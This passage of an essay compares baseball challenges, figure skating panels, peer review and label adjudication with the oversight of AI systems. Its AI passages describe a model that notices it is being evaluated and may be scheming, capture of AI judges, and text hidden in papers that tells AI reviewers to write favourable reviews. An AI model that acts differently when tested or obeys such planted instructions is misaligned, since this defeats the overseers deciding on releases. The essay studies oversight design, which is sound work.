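To challenge a call worth 0.3 runs, a player needs to be only 40 percent sure it was wrong, compared with 80 percent for a call worth 0.05 runs. A team that follows this rule accepts that it will lose many of its most important challenges. Late in the game, an unused challenge is worth almost nothing, so it makes sense to use one even if it will probably fail.

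Players appear to reason roughly this way. The table uses figures through mid-June from Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*.

| Situation | Challenges | Won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First inning, two challenges left | 407 | 60.2 |
| Ninth inning, two challenges left | 300 | 36.3 |
| First pitch to a batter | 967 | 58.9 |
| Three balls and two strikes | 410 | 38.3 |
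| Bases empty | 2,310 | 55.1 |
| Bases loaded | 189 | 41.3 |

The success rate of challenges falls between the first inning and the ninth because players become less selective, not because umpires become much more accurate. Which pitches players choose to challenge also affects comparisons between umpires. Players won only 5 of their first 19 challenges against David Rackley, which could mean that Rackley was unusually accurate or that the players chose badly.

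Umpires miscalled about 7.2 percent of called pitches in 2025, the last season before challenges. If they still missed 10.9 calls a game in 2026, players corrected about one in five of them (2.3 a game), which would raise the share of correct calls from 92.8 to about 94.3 percent. This is approximate because the official strike zone has changed. Umpire Scorecards estimates that judging earlier calls by the new zone lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point. It also warns against comparing its 2026 scores with those of earlier years, when it counted only near-certain errors as mistakes.

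A company that counted successful appeals against its reviewers would face the same difficulty. A low number might mean the reviewers were accurate, the appellants were poor at spotting errors, or the appellants were saving their appeals. To learn the error rate, the company would have to check a random sample of all decisions, contested or not.

### Errors that nobody appeals

Most wrong calls stand, sometimes because the team has run out of challenges or the call is worth too little to risk one, but often because the player fails to challenge a call worth challenging. The Arizona Daily Star described a game in which the umpire called a ball on a pitch that should have struck out Junior Caminero of the Tampa Bay Rays. The catcher, Gabriel Moreno, did not challenge, and Caminero hit the next pitch for a three-run homer. Baseball Savant calculates that catchers on average gained only 40 percent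 of the runs available from wrong calls they could have challenged. Jonah Heim, the best of them, gained 53 percent.

Challenging calls is a skill in itself. The Associated Press reports that the Cincinnati Reds gained 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, while Cleveland lost 13.4. By the usual rule of thumb that ten runs are worth one win, the gap is about three wins between teams that faced the same umpires under the same rules.

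Skill at challenging also differs between the fielding side and the batter. By mid-June catchers and pitchers had won 1,395 reversals and batters 978. Catchers exploit this gap by framing, which means catching a pitch outside the zone so that it looks like a strike. The batter has a worse view than the catcher and must spot a miss that the catcher is trying to hide. TSN (2026) reports that challenges have left catchers fewer chances to steal strikes this way, but that framing remains an important skill. Baseball evens out the advantage because each team both bats and fields, but in a debate between a strong AI system and a weaker critic, the critic would have the worse view throughout.

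### Appeals without a camera

A small number of appeals is useful in baseball because both teams trust the measurement that settles each one, and players on both sides can usually tell which calls are doubtful. The limit stops them from contesting everything. Because a team keeps a successful challenge, players don't have to ignore a clear error in the first inning to save a challenge for the ninth.

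The first condition fails for an unverifiable claim, because no measurement can settle the appeal in time. A developer could replace the camera with a more senior judge, but this changes which decisions are worth appealing. Suppose the employee approves the research paper about the next model, and the critic may appeal twice to a senior researcher. The chance of winning an appeal, p in the break-even formula, is almost exactly the chance that the umpire was wrong when a camera decides, but here it is the chance that the senior researcher will disagree with the employee. If neither of them thinks file names matter, the critic has no reason to appeal on its best objection, but it does have reason to appeal on a false one that the senior researcher would find persuasive.

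The rule that returns successful appeals then rewards critics for predicting the senior researcher's opinions, and a critic that finds real but unfashionable errors runs out of appeals. The share of appeals that succeed would measure disagreement between two judges without showing which one was right.

The second condition may still hold in AI oversight. An AI critic might recognise a doubtful step in a proof or an experiment better than the judge does, and a limit on appeals would force it to name the steps it doubts most. But the critic also needs a reason to appeal. Every wrong call in baseball hurts one of the two teams, and that team may challenge it. If two AI systems share a mistake, or both benefit from the same wrong verdict, neither has a reason to appeal.

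Limited appeals therefore suit claims that can be checked, but only with a lot of work. The developer could allow the critic two such checks, not counting any that expose an error. The critic might use the first to repeat the evaluation with a neutral file name. If the model's behaviour changed, the employee would no longer have to rely on which system sounded more convincing about whether the model had noticed. No such test would be available before the release decision for the further claim that the model will behave the same way in real use.

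The comparison also weakens as the stakes rise. A season contains hundreds of thousands of calls, most of them worth a small fraction of a run, and the league can accept a system that corrects about one error in five. That rate would be far too low for decisions about releasing dangerous models.

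## Figure skating judges and bloc voting

A panel of judges scores each figure skating performance, usually nine at the Olympics, whereas a single umpire calls each pitch in baseball. A panel protects skaters fairly well against one judge who errs or cheats, but much less well against several who act together. Video cannot show how well a couple interpreted the music, and many judges have ties to national skating federations that want their own skaters to win.

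### The 2002 pairs event

Until 2002, each judge gave two marks of up to 6.0, one for technical merit and one for artistic impression, and ranked the skaters by the total. A pair won if five of the nine judges ranked it first, even if the other four ranked it last.

At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, the Russians Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze beat the Canadians Jamie Salé and David Pelletier by five judges to four, so one different vote would have changed the winner. The judges from Russia, China, Poland, Ukraine and France ranked the Russians first. The judges from Canada, the United States, Germany and Japan preferred the Canadians, as did most observers.

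The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, then said that the French federation had pressured her to vote for the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing. She later retracted the claim. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions*, the International Olympic Committee gave the Canadians a second gold medal. The International Skating Union (ISU), the sport's world federation, found Le Gougne guilty of misconduct and suspended both her and the French federation's president, Didier Gailhaguet, for three years.

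The marks are weaker evidence than her first statement. In *Judging Debacle in Pairs Figure Skating*, the statistician John Michael Linacre identifies a block of four judges and notes that the Polish and Ukrainian judges were more lenient with the Russians than with their own skaters. But a shared preference for the Russian style could also produce such a block.

Clearer evidence of a trade had emerged four years earlier. Time reports that the Canadian judge Jean Senft had complained that judges were agreeing on results in advance, and officials demanded proof. At the 1998 Olympics, she recorded a phone call in which the Ukrainian judge Yuri Balkov offered to support a Canadian couple if she voted for Ukrainian skaters. The ISU suspended Balkov for a year and Senft for six months, which gave other judges little reason to report what they heard.

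### Telling favouritism from taste

A judge who gives compatriots high marks may be honest, because judges and skaters from the same country often learn the same ideas of good skating. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, Zitzewitz (2006) examined 16 skating events from the two seasons before the reforms, looking for patterns that shared taste could not easily explain.

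In a first comparison of marks for the same performance, judges scored skaters from their own country higher than the other judges did, by 0.45 standard deviations of the panel's marks. This gap might still reflect differences in taste.

The second step was to look at the other judges, who gave a skater higher marks when the skater had a compatriot on the panel. Suppose an Italian judge marks a Polish skater at two events, and only the second panel has a Polish member. The Italian judge's taste is the same at both events, so it would not explain a higher mark at the second. Zitzewitz interprets the higher marks as vote trading, in which judges help each other's skaters and expect the favour to be returned.

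The compatriot judge raised the skater's mark about three times as much as each of the other judges did. On a panel of nine, if each of the other eight judges added one unit, the compatriot added about three, so the others supplied about 73 percent of the benefit. Comparing only the compatriot's mark with the panel's average would miss most of the advantage, because the average had risen too.

Zitzewitz also tried every way of dividing the ten leading countries into two blocs, allowing some to belong to neither. The best fit put Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in one bloc and France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in the other, and left China and Japan in neither. This split resembles the alleged alliances of 2002, although the calculation left out the disputed pairs event.

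Not everyone accepts that this is vote trading. Braeunig (2025) reviewed 68 works in *National bias in international sports judging* and concluded that clear empirical evidence of vote trading is missing. Judges may just dislike being outliers. If they expect the Polish judge to mark a Polish skater generously, they may raise their own marks to stay close, without any deal.

Later data also give some reason to suspect deals. In events from 2003 to 2009, a compatriot on a skater's own panel raised the judged part of the score by 0.39 points, and a compatriot on the panel for another discipline at the same event raised it by 0.09. A trade between pairs and ice dancing judges would explain the second effect, which fear of standing out from one's own panel doesn't. But the effect is small, and no analysis of this kind can show which marks were right. A compatriot judge might sometimes offset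 a prejudice against a skater.

### Who appoints the judges

Ski jumping judges also favour their compatriots, but Zitzewitz found that the other four judges on the panel marked those jumpers slightly lower, which cancelled the advantage.

One possible reason is who picks the judges. Zitzewitz (2014) explains in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* that ski jumping's international federation chose the Olympic judges and tended to pick the least biased ones, while in skating, national federations chose them and tended to pick the most biased. Ski jumping judges who wanted to reach the Olympics therefore had reason to restrain themselves at lesser competitions, and they did show less favouritism there. Skating judges showed more favouritism at lesser competitions, perhaps to please the federations that would nominate them.

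This is the same kind of capture as in securities arbitration, except that each federation appoints its own judge instead of striking unfriendly ones. However, the comparison covers only two sports, and they differ in many other ways. Braeunig reports that later research disputes the ski jumping result. One study found that ski jumping judges reinforced each other's favouritism, but only at events without spectators, and another found that much of the apparent reaction disappeared after accounting for home advantage.

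### Trimmed averages and random selection

The ISU voted for a new judging system four months after the 2002 Games. It introduced anonymous marks and random selection in the 2002–03 season, then phased in new scoring over the next two seasons.

Under the new scoring, each jump, spin or other element has a base value that depends on its difficulty. A separate technical panel checks which elements the skater performed. The judges grade how well the skater performed each one, originally on a scale from −3 to +3, and score as many as five broader qualities, such as choreography, out of 10. For each item, the system takes a trimmed mean, dropping the highest and lowest marks and averaging the rest.

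Suppose nine honest judges mark a skater's choreography. Three give 7.75, three give 8.00 and three give 8.25. Now suppose that either one or all three of the judges who would have given 8.00 give 9.50 instead.

| Way of combining the marks | No biased judges | One biased judge | Three biased judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 8.00 | 8.17 | 8.50 |
| Trimmed mean | 8.00 | 8.04 | 8.46 |
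| Median (the middle mark) | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.25 |

With one biased judge, trimming removes the 9.50 and a 7.75. The other seven marks add up to 56.25, so their average is 8.04. This is still slightly too high because trimming removes the 9.50 instead of an 8.25. With three biased judges, trimming removes only one of the three inflated marks. The remaining seven marks add up to 59.25, so their average is 8.46, almost as high as the ordinary average.

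A minority of judges has less influence on the median, but five judges who all gave 9.50 would set it at 9.50. The old ranking system had the same weakness, since it gave a minority little influence but let a bare majority decide everything.

Random selection was meant to make deals between judges less reliable. Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance* describes how a computer picked nine of 12 judges, whose marks were then trimmed. The ISU argued that a group would need more members to be certain of affecting the result. But if three of the 12 judges are biased, on average 2.25 of them are picked, which is still a quarter of the panel. Random selection therefore leaves the expected bias almost unchanged and makes the result depend more on luck. At the 2006 World Championships, the silver and bronze medallists in pairs would have swapped places if all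 the judges' marks had counted.

### Anonymous marks

The ISU gave two reasons for making judges' marks anonymous. A federation could not punish a judge without knowing how the judge had voted, and a judge who had agreed to trade votes could secretly break the deal. Secret ballots protect voters from bribery and threats in the same way. Critics replied that anonymity would also stop outsiders from spotting biased judges. The American federation kept publishing judges' names with their marks at its national events.

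In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2012, later published in a journal), Zitzewitz measured the total benefit to skaters of having a compatriot on the panel when judges' marks were anonymous. He could not tell which mark came from the compatriot, so he compared each skater's marks at events with and without one.

Before the scandal, a compatriot judge raised a skater's combined mark by 0.053 on the old 12-point scale. With anonymous judges and the same scale, the benefit rose about 20 percent, to 0.064, even though panels had grown from an average of 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted any one judge's influence. Under the new scoring, the benefit was 0.61 points on an average program score of 59. Relative to the differences between skaters, this was about the same as under the old scale with anonymous judges.

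Skaters' base values did not rise when a compatriot was judging, which suggests that they were not attempting harder programs. The extra points came from the parts of the score that judges control.

The 20 percent increase was not statistically significant, and the estimate from before the scandal was too imprecise to rule out zero. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that anonymity reduced favouritism, but only weak evidence that it made favouritism worse. Braeunig cites a 2024 study which found that open marks did not reduce bias in skating either, though it did not correct for some judges giving everyone higher marks.

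Anonymity also left the ISU to monitor its judges alone, and a single internal monitor is easier to capture than many outside ones. The ISU had promised to monitor thoroughly, but it removed judges' identities from some score sheets it had already published. Zitzewitz argues that publishing marks lets anyone monitor the judges, and that competition between outside analysts encourages honest reporting.

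According to a news story reposted on Golden Skate, a skating forum, the panel for the women's free skate at the 2014 Olympics included Balkov, the judge suspended after the 1998 recording, and the wife of the Russian federation's general director. A Russian skater won a disputed gold medal, but because judging was anonymous, the public could no longer see how either judge had marked her. The ISU abandoned anonymity in 2016. By 2018, BuzzFeed News could analyse named judges' marks, and it found that judges favoured skaters from their own countries in all four disciplines.

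### The 2026 Olympic ice dance

At the Milan Cortina Olympics in February 2026, the French couple Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron beat the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates 225.82 to 224.39. In the free dance, the French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, scored the French couple nearly eight points higher than the Americans. Newsday (2026) reports that the Americans would have won without Dabouis's marks.

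Trimming works on each item separately, so it offers limited protection in a contest this close. A judge can be slightly generous on many items without giving the highest mark on most of them, and the generous marks that aren't the highest still count.

The ISU said that differences between judges were normal and that it had "full confidence in the scores given". Within days, nearly 17,000 people had signed a petition for an investigation, according to Reuters' *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026). An unsigned memo on a fan forum, *2026 Olympics* (2026), concluded that national bias had probably decided the gold medal. But one competition is not enough to distinguish bias from taste, and unlike in the earlier scandals, there was no recorded phone call or confession. Publishing each judge's marks by name let the public see the discrepancy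 at once but did not provide a way to correct it.

Lenta.ru's *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026) reports that the ISU will discuss letting skaters challenge judges' marks. A challenge could settle whether a skater took off from the correct edge, but not how good the choreography was.

### Panels of AI judges

Suppose the AI company replaces the employee who reviews the research agent's paper with nine reviewers, three of whom belong to the team that wants to release the next model. Dropping the highest and lowest scores would remove little of the bias. In a simple vote to accept or reject, the three would need only two more votes for a majority. Before relying on the number of reviewers, the company should therefore check what they have in common, including who appointed them and whether they gain from the same verdict. For AI judges, it should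 also check whether they are copies of the agent's own model.

The company could run a version of Zitzewitz's test on AI judges by giving one judge the same paper several times and changing only which other judges it is told are on the panel. If the verdict changed, the judge would be responding to something other than the evidence. The company can repeat the same case as often as it likes, whereas skating researchers have to wait for similar panels to occur.

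Secrecy needs to be more selective than it was in skating. Hiding a reviewer's verdict from the release team protects the reviewer from pressure, but hiding it from everyone also makes bias harder to detect. The company could withhold reviewers' names from the parties until the decision is final and give auditors the full record of who voted for what. At least some of those auditors should not report to the managers who want the release.

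Vote trading may be less of a problem with AI judges. Skating judges meet repeatedly and can return favours, while an AI judge that keeps no memory between cases and cannot communicate with the other judges has no obvious way to enforce a deal. But copies of one model may still share a bias without any deal, and the test above would not detect it.

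## Conference reviewers and journal editors

In scientific peer review, researchers read an unpublished paper by others in their field and advise a conference or journal on whether to accept it. Organisers have tested what a different panel would have decided by giving the same papers to two panels, whereas researchers who study figure skating can only estimate this.

### From reviewers to a final decision

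*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, reviewed papers in 2021. Nearly every paper had at least three reviewers, who scored it from 1 to 10. The authors could reply, and the reviewers then discussed the paper. An area chair weighed the reviews and recommended a decision, a senior area chair checked that different area chairs were applying similar standards, and four program chairs made the final decisions. The conference accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions. Four people cannot read that many papers, so area chairs probably decided most cases in practice. At a journal, a single editor usually chooses the reviewers, reads their reports and decides.

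Later events can show that accepting a paper was a mistake, for example when a journal retracts (formally withdraws) it for faked data, but no later measurement can show that a decision was right. Nobody rechecks most papers, and citations measure attention, which acceptance helps to create. Reviewers and editors also judge whether the work is interesting enough, a question that may have no right answer.

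In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat a paper's true quality as unobservable and define the goal of review as finding the average score that all eligible reviewers would give. That average can be measured in principle, but under this definition any mistake that most reviewers share is treated as correct.

### The same papers before two committees

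Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, randomly picked about a tenth of that year's 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired the 2021 program, repeated the experiment with 882 papers without telling the committees.

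| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 43 | 203 |
| Split decisions (%) | 25.9 | 23.0 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected (%) | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted (%) | 17.5 | 14.9 |

About half the accepted papers would therefore have been rejected if the conference had used different reviewers. The 2014 figure is imprecise because each committee accepted fewer than 50 papers, but the larger experiment gave almost the same result.

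Agreement on 74 percent of papers in 2014 sounds better than it is, because both committees rejected most of what they saw. One accepted 25.9 percent of the papers and the other 26.5 percent. If they had chosen papers at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.259 × 0.265 + 0.741 × 0.735 = 0.613 of them. Kappa, which subtracts this chance agreement, is:

(0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33

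This is fairly weak agreement. The same calculation for 2021 gives about 0.34.

The 2021 figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6 percent. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses this second figure. Huang also used public review scores to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR, another machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. The estimates were between 20 and 25 percent, with no clear trend. They may be too low, since the method underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment.

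Authors knew that their papers were in the experiment, which may have affected the results. For 50 papers in 2021, the authors responded only to the reviews of the copy with the higher score. This could have increased disagreement between some committees, although the conference accepted only two of those papers.

A committee's unanimity was not a reliable sign that another committee would agree. On 24 papers in 2021, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. They also differed on which papers needed an ethics review. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three in common.

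### Why committees disagree

Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into three parts: a quality all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, the shared part and the personal part each explained about half the variation in scores. They call the shared part objective quality, but their method cannot distinguish quality from a prejudice all reviewers share.

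Reviewers also notice different things. Liu and colleagues used a language model to break the reviews from the 2021 experiment into separate criticisms, and found that only 34 percent also came up in the other committee's reviews. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6 percent of the issues that a large group of similar reviewers would eventually raise.

The papers clearly contradicted 18 percent of the criticisms that were specific enough to check. The true share of reviewer mistakes may be lower, because Liu and colleagues checked the final versions, and authors may have already fixed the problems that reviewers pointed out.

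Their remedy is a checklist based on issues that reviewers of the same paper tend to raise independently. A language model checks each item against the paper and shows reviewers the results. In a trial with 20 people, the checklist reduced the error in their ranking of papers from 0.48 to 0.22. The researchers measured that error against the 2021 conference's ranking, so the trial shows that people agreed more with earlier reviewers, not that they judged the papers more accurately. Liu and colleagues also warn that a shared checklist can draw everyone's attention away from whatever it omits. If the checklist did not mention file names, reviewers of the research agent's paper would agree more with each other but would probably be even less likely to notice the file name that revealed the test.

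Even without a checklist, AI reviewers can be more consistent than people. *APRES* (2026) compares the decisions of different language models, and of the same model run twice, and finds that they can disagree significantly less often than the NeurIPS committees did.

### Review scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence stress that consistent decisions can still be wrong. They looked for an outside sign of correctness by counting how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers after seven years.

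Among the 414 papers presented at the conference, review scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Reviewers' answers to a separate question about whether the paper might have a major impact were slightly better predictors, at 0.16. The best predictor was how confident reviewers were in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers may also find easier to use and cite.

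Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. For these, scores correlated weakly but significantly with citations, at 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

The second half of this conclusion is less secure than it sounds. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and this narrow range makes a correlation with citations harder to detect. Popular topics and useful tools also attract citations, while reviewers were asked to judge rigour and originality as well, so a sound paper that nobody cites is not evidence of a bad decision. The follow-up shows that high scores did not predict influence, but it cannot show how many decisions were wrong.

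### A famous name on the manuscript

Some errors make reviewers more consistent. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested whether an author's reputation changes how reviewers judge a paper. They used a finance paper by two members of their team: Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42.

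A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent reports. The main comparison covers the 313 whose invitation named no author, so an author's name could not have influenced their decision to take part. Each then received a manuscript that named only Smith, only Inoua or no author.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection (%) | Recommended acceptance or minor changes (%) |
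|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65 | 10 |
| None | 110 | 48 | 24 |
| Smith | 102 | 23 | 59 |

The text was otherwise identical, and the researchers had not posted it online, so reviewers could not look up the authors. Those who saw Smith's name even rated the paper's figures and tables higher. The effect on publication could be large, because papers that got past this journal's first round of review had a 93 percent chance of eventually being accepted and published.

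An author's strong record is some evidence of careful work, but the editor already knows who wrote the paper and needs reviewers to judge it independently.

These figures also show how a bias can increase agreement. Two reviewers picked at random would agree on whether to reject the manuscript about 50 percent of the time when it showed no name, and about 65 percent of the time when it showed Smith's. If two committees both knew the author's name, their shared bias would look like reliability in an experiment like the one at NeurIPS.

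The experiment used only one paper and an extreme difference in fame, so the effect is probably smaller in most cases. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts, varied the author's country and university, and found only weak evidence of bias. However, in a 2017 experiment at the WSDM conference, reviewers who could see authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions, according to *Publishing Without Journals* (2026).

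Hiding authors' names is an easy remedy, and NeurIPS already does it. An AI company could do the same by not telling reviewers which model wrote a research paper or how well that model's earlier papers did.

### Finding captured editors

Reviewers who favour a laureate may be honest, but some editors are not. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for dishonest editors as part of their work on paper mills, businesses that mass-produce fake or worthless research papers and sell them to people who need publications. They used data from PLOS ONE, which names the editor who handled each article. For each of the journal's 18,329 editors, they counted how many articles the editor had accepted and how many of those the journal later retracted. They then calculated how likely that many retractions would be if retractions were distributed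 among editors by chance, allowing for the different retraction rate in each year.

If an editor accepted 100 articles, each with a 0.25 percent chance of retraction (about the journal's overall rate), the probability of three or more retractions would be only about 0.2 percent. But if all 18,329 editors had accepted 100 articles each, nearly 40 would have reached three by chance. Richardson and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold, set so that no more than about 5 percent of the editors they flagged should be false alarms.

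This test flagged 22 editors. A second version flagged 33 by counting articles with comments on PubPeer, a website where scientists mostly report problems with published work. The researchers also looked for authors whose papers went to flagged editors unusually often. In all, they identified 45 suspicious editors, or 0.25 percent of the journal's editors. These editors had handled 1.3 percent of the journal's articles but 30.2 percent of the retracted ones. By these figures, the journal had retracted about 6 percent of the articles they accepted, compared with about 0.2 percent of those accepted by other editors.

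The researchers then mapped which editors had handled each other's papers. One group of editors in four countries, active between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another. PLOS ONE has retracted more than half the articles these editors accepted, with nearly identical notices citing concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review. Editors were supposed to receive papers at random, but willing editors were hard to find and authors could suggest names, so an author had a good chance of getting a particular editor. Influence over the choice of editor was enough to bias the decisions, as influence over the choice of arbitrator was in securities arbitration.

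A flagged editor might be careless rather than corrupt, or might work in a field that paper mills target. The researchers could test the second possibility only in cell biology, the one field with enough retractions, and their conclusions held there. Retractions are also not fully independent evidence. A publisher that suspects an editor may review everything the editor accepted and retract many articles together, which makes the editor's record look worse.

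The audit also covers only fraud that somebody has found, so it would miss an editor who accepted only fraudulent papers that went undetected. Richardson and colleagues identified 2,213 articles that PubPeer comments linked through duplicated images, a common sign of fabrication, and publishers had retracted only 34 percent of them.

Fraudsters also adapt when publishers or indexing services act. A business called ARDA, which guarantees publication in a list of journals, advertised 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. After Scopus, a major index of research, dropped several of them in 2020 and 2021, ARDA removed them from its list and added others. A single audit that found the old journals would have missed their replacements.

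### Bribes and undisclosed ties

*Paper trail* (Joelving, 2024), an investigation for the journal *Science*, reported that paper mills, firms that sell fake papers, had begun bribing journal editors. According to Research Professional News, the investigation identified more than 30 editors of reputable journals who appeared to have acted improperly.

Nick Wise, a Cambridge researcher who studies fluid dynamics and investigates fraud, had found the offers on Facebook. In *welcome agent cooperate with us* (2024), Wise quotes one offer of $500 to $800 per paper. Another offer was to list the editor as second or third author, a reward that leaves no bank record. GWU's *Paper Mills Are Bribing Journal Editors as Retractions Soar* says some payments reached $20,000 and one list contained more than 50 editors who had signed up.

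Reviewers and editors can be captured without being paid. In 2025 the publisher Frontiers announced that it would retract 122 articles in five of its journals because authors and editors had reviewed each other's work without disclosing their ties. Its announcement, *Frontiers' Research Integrity team uncovers peer review manipulation network* (2025), says that the same people had published more than 4,000 articles with seven other publishers. Retraction Watch's *Frontiers to retract 122 articles, links thousands in other publishers’ journals* (2025) reports that the investigation began when a reader noticed undisclosed conflicts of interest. Frontiers could not determine whether every author, editor and reviewer involved had known about the misconduct.

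Peer review can also be manipulated through guest editors, whom journals appoint to run a single special issue. In 2026 one Elsevier journal retracted 120 papers from special issues after finding "widespread manipulation of the peer-review process", according to Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues*.

### Fake reviewers and hidden text

In its *4 August 2022 Statement*, Frontiers described a ring of researchers who created false accounts and assigned editors and reviewers with fake or stolen identities to their own papers. Frontiers retracted 13 articles. Adding reviewers doesn't protect a journal if one person controls all their accounts, so the journal has to verify reviewers' identities before relying on their recommendations.

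A newer way to manipulate reviewers who rely on AI is to hide text in a paper that a person will not see but a language model will read, telling the model to write a favourable review. Some researchers have been caught trying this, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). ICML, another large machine learning conference, banned the practice for 2026 and scanned submissions for such text.

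ICML's organisers used the same trick to catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI. Each reviewer worked under a policy that either banned AI models or allowed them for limited purposes, and nobody who strongly preferred to use AI was assigned to the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They hid an instruction in every paper telling any AI model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so an honest reviewer had less than a one in ten billion chance of using a given pair. A person then checked every match.

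They found violations in 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Many of these people were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a penalty. The true number of violations was probably higher, because the method mostly catches people who paste a model's output straight into the form, and anyone who knows about the hidden text can remove it. Agarwal and colleagues could prove that a reviewer had broken the rule, but they stress that they did not judge the quality of the reviews.

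In 2026 NeurIPS also tested hidden text in papers. The test was meant to protect reviewers' decisions, but it briefly changed one. The computer scientist Sören Auer told The Transmitter that he initially rejected a paper because its authors seemed to have planted the hidden instructions. He withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper.

### Clearly weak papers and matters of taste

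Peer review looks better if its main purpose is to remove weak papers. In 2021, when one committee rejected a paper, there was an 85 percent chance that the other did too. A committee choosing at random would have rejected 77 percent, so most of that figure reflects how many papers the conference rejects. But the citation evidence also suggests that reviewers recognise weak work more easily than they rank strong work. The two committees rarely agreed on the best papers. They chose 29 and 25 for special presentation, and only three were the same.

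Many split decisions were also close calls. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs of the split papers what had happened. The chairs described the paper as a borderline case with no real disagreement in 48 percent of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45 percent, and preferred the other committee's decision in 7 percent. The share of split decisions in 2021 falls from 23 to 16 percent after accounting for the committees' own notes about which decisions could have gone either way.

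Cortes and Lawrence go further and warn against trying to remove subjective opinion from reviewing. Researchers reasonably disagree about what is new or important. When committees make mistakes, it may be better for science that they make different ones, because another committee can then accept a good but unusual paper that the first rejected. Of the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, 427 had appeared at other conferences or in journals.

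This defence doesn't cover every disagreement, because in some cases one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The 2021 conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee approved it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. Under that exception, it rejected four papers that one of the committees had accepted.

### Repeated reviews and audits of AI work

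An AI company could run the NeurIPS experiment on its own reviewers by sending a random tenth of the research agent's papers to two people, without telling either about the other, and calculating kappa. A low kappa would mean that verdicts depend heavily on who reviews the paper. A high kappa would be less informative, because the two reviewers might share a blind spot.

The company could also copy the audit of editors. It would record who approved each paper and which reviewers the authors had asked for, then check whether a few people had approved most of the papers that later proved faulty. As with the arbitrators, this could expose capture that no single approval revealed, but it would miss any bias that all the reviewers shared and any fault that no one later found.

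Repeating decisions measures reliability, and auditing them can expose capture, but neither measures accuracy. Planting known flaws in some papers would help measure it, but only for the kinds of flaw the company thought to plant.

Disagreement between reviewers is also harder to excuse as a matter of taste in AI oversight than at a conference. Two reviewers may reasonably differ about whether a paper is exciting, but if they differ about whether the next model is scheming, at least one of them is wrong. And while a rejected author can submit the paper elsewhere, nobody may be able to undo the release of a dangerous model. NeurIPS could accept a paper that only one committee liked without much harm, but a company deciding on a release should require both reviewers to approve. In the 2014 experiment, that rule would have cut acceptances to 22, about half of what either committee accepted alone.

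## Adjudicated labels in medical and language data

AI developers may use the label for one photograph or sentence to train and test models for years. They usually want a single answer for each item, called a gold label. Several people, known as annotators, label the item separately, and if they disagree, a rule turns their answers into one. Many datasets keep only this final label, so later users cannot tell whether the annotators agreed.

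### How a gold label is made

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compares ways of labelling photographs of the retina. Doctors use these photographs to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and grade it as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative.

Suppose Doctors A and B see no disease in a photograph and Doctor C sees moderate disease. The label depends on the rule for settling disagreements:

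- Under a majority vote, the label is "none".
- Under senior adjudication, two doctors grade first and a more senior one decides if they differ. Doctors A and C disagree, and the senior specialist calls the disease mild.
- Under discussion, Doctor C points out a small bleed that the others missed, and all three agree on "moderate".

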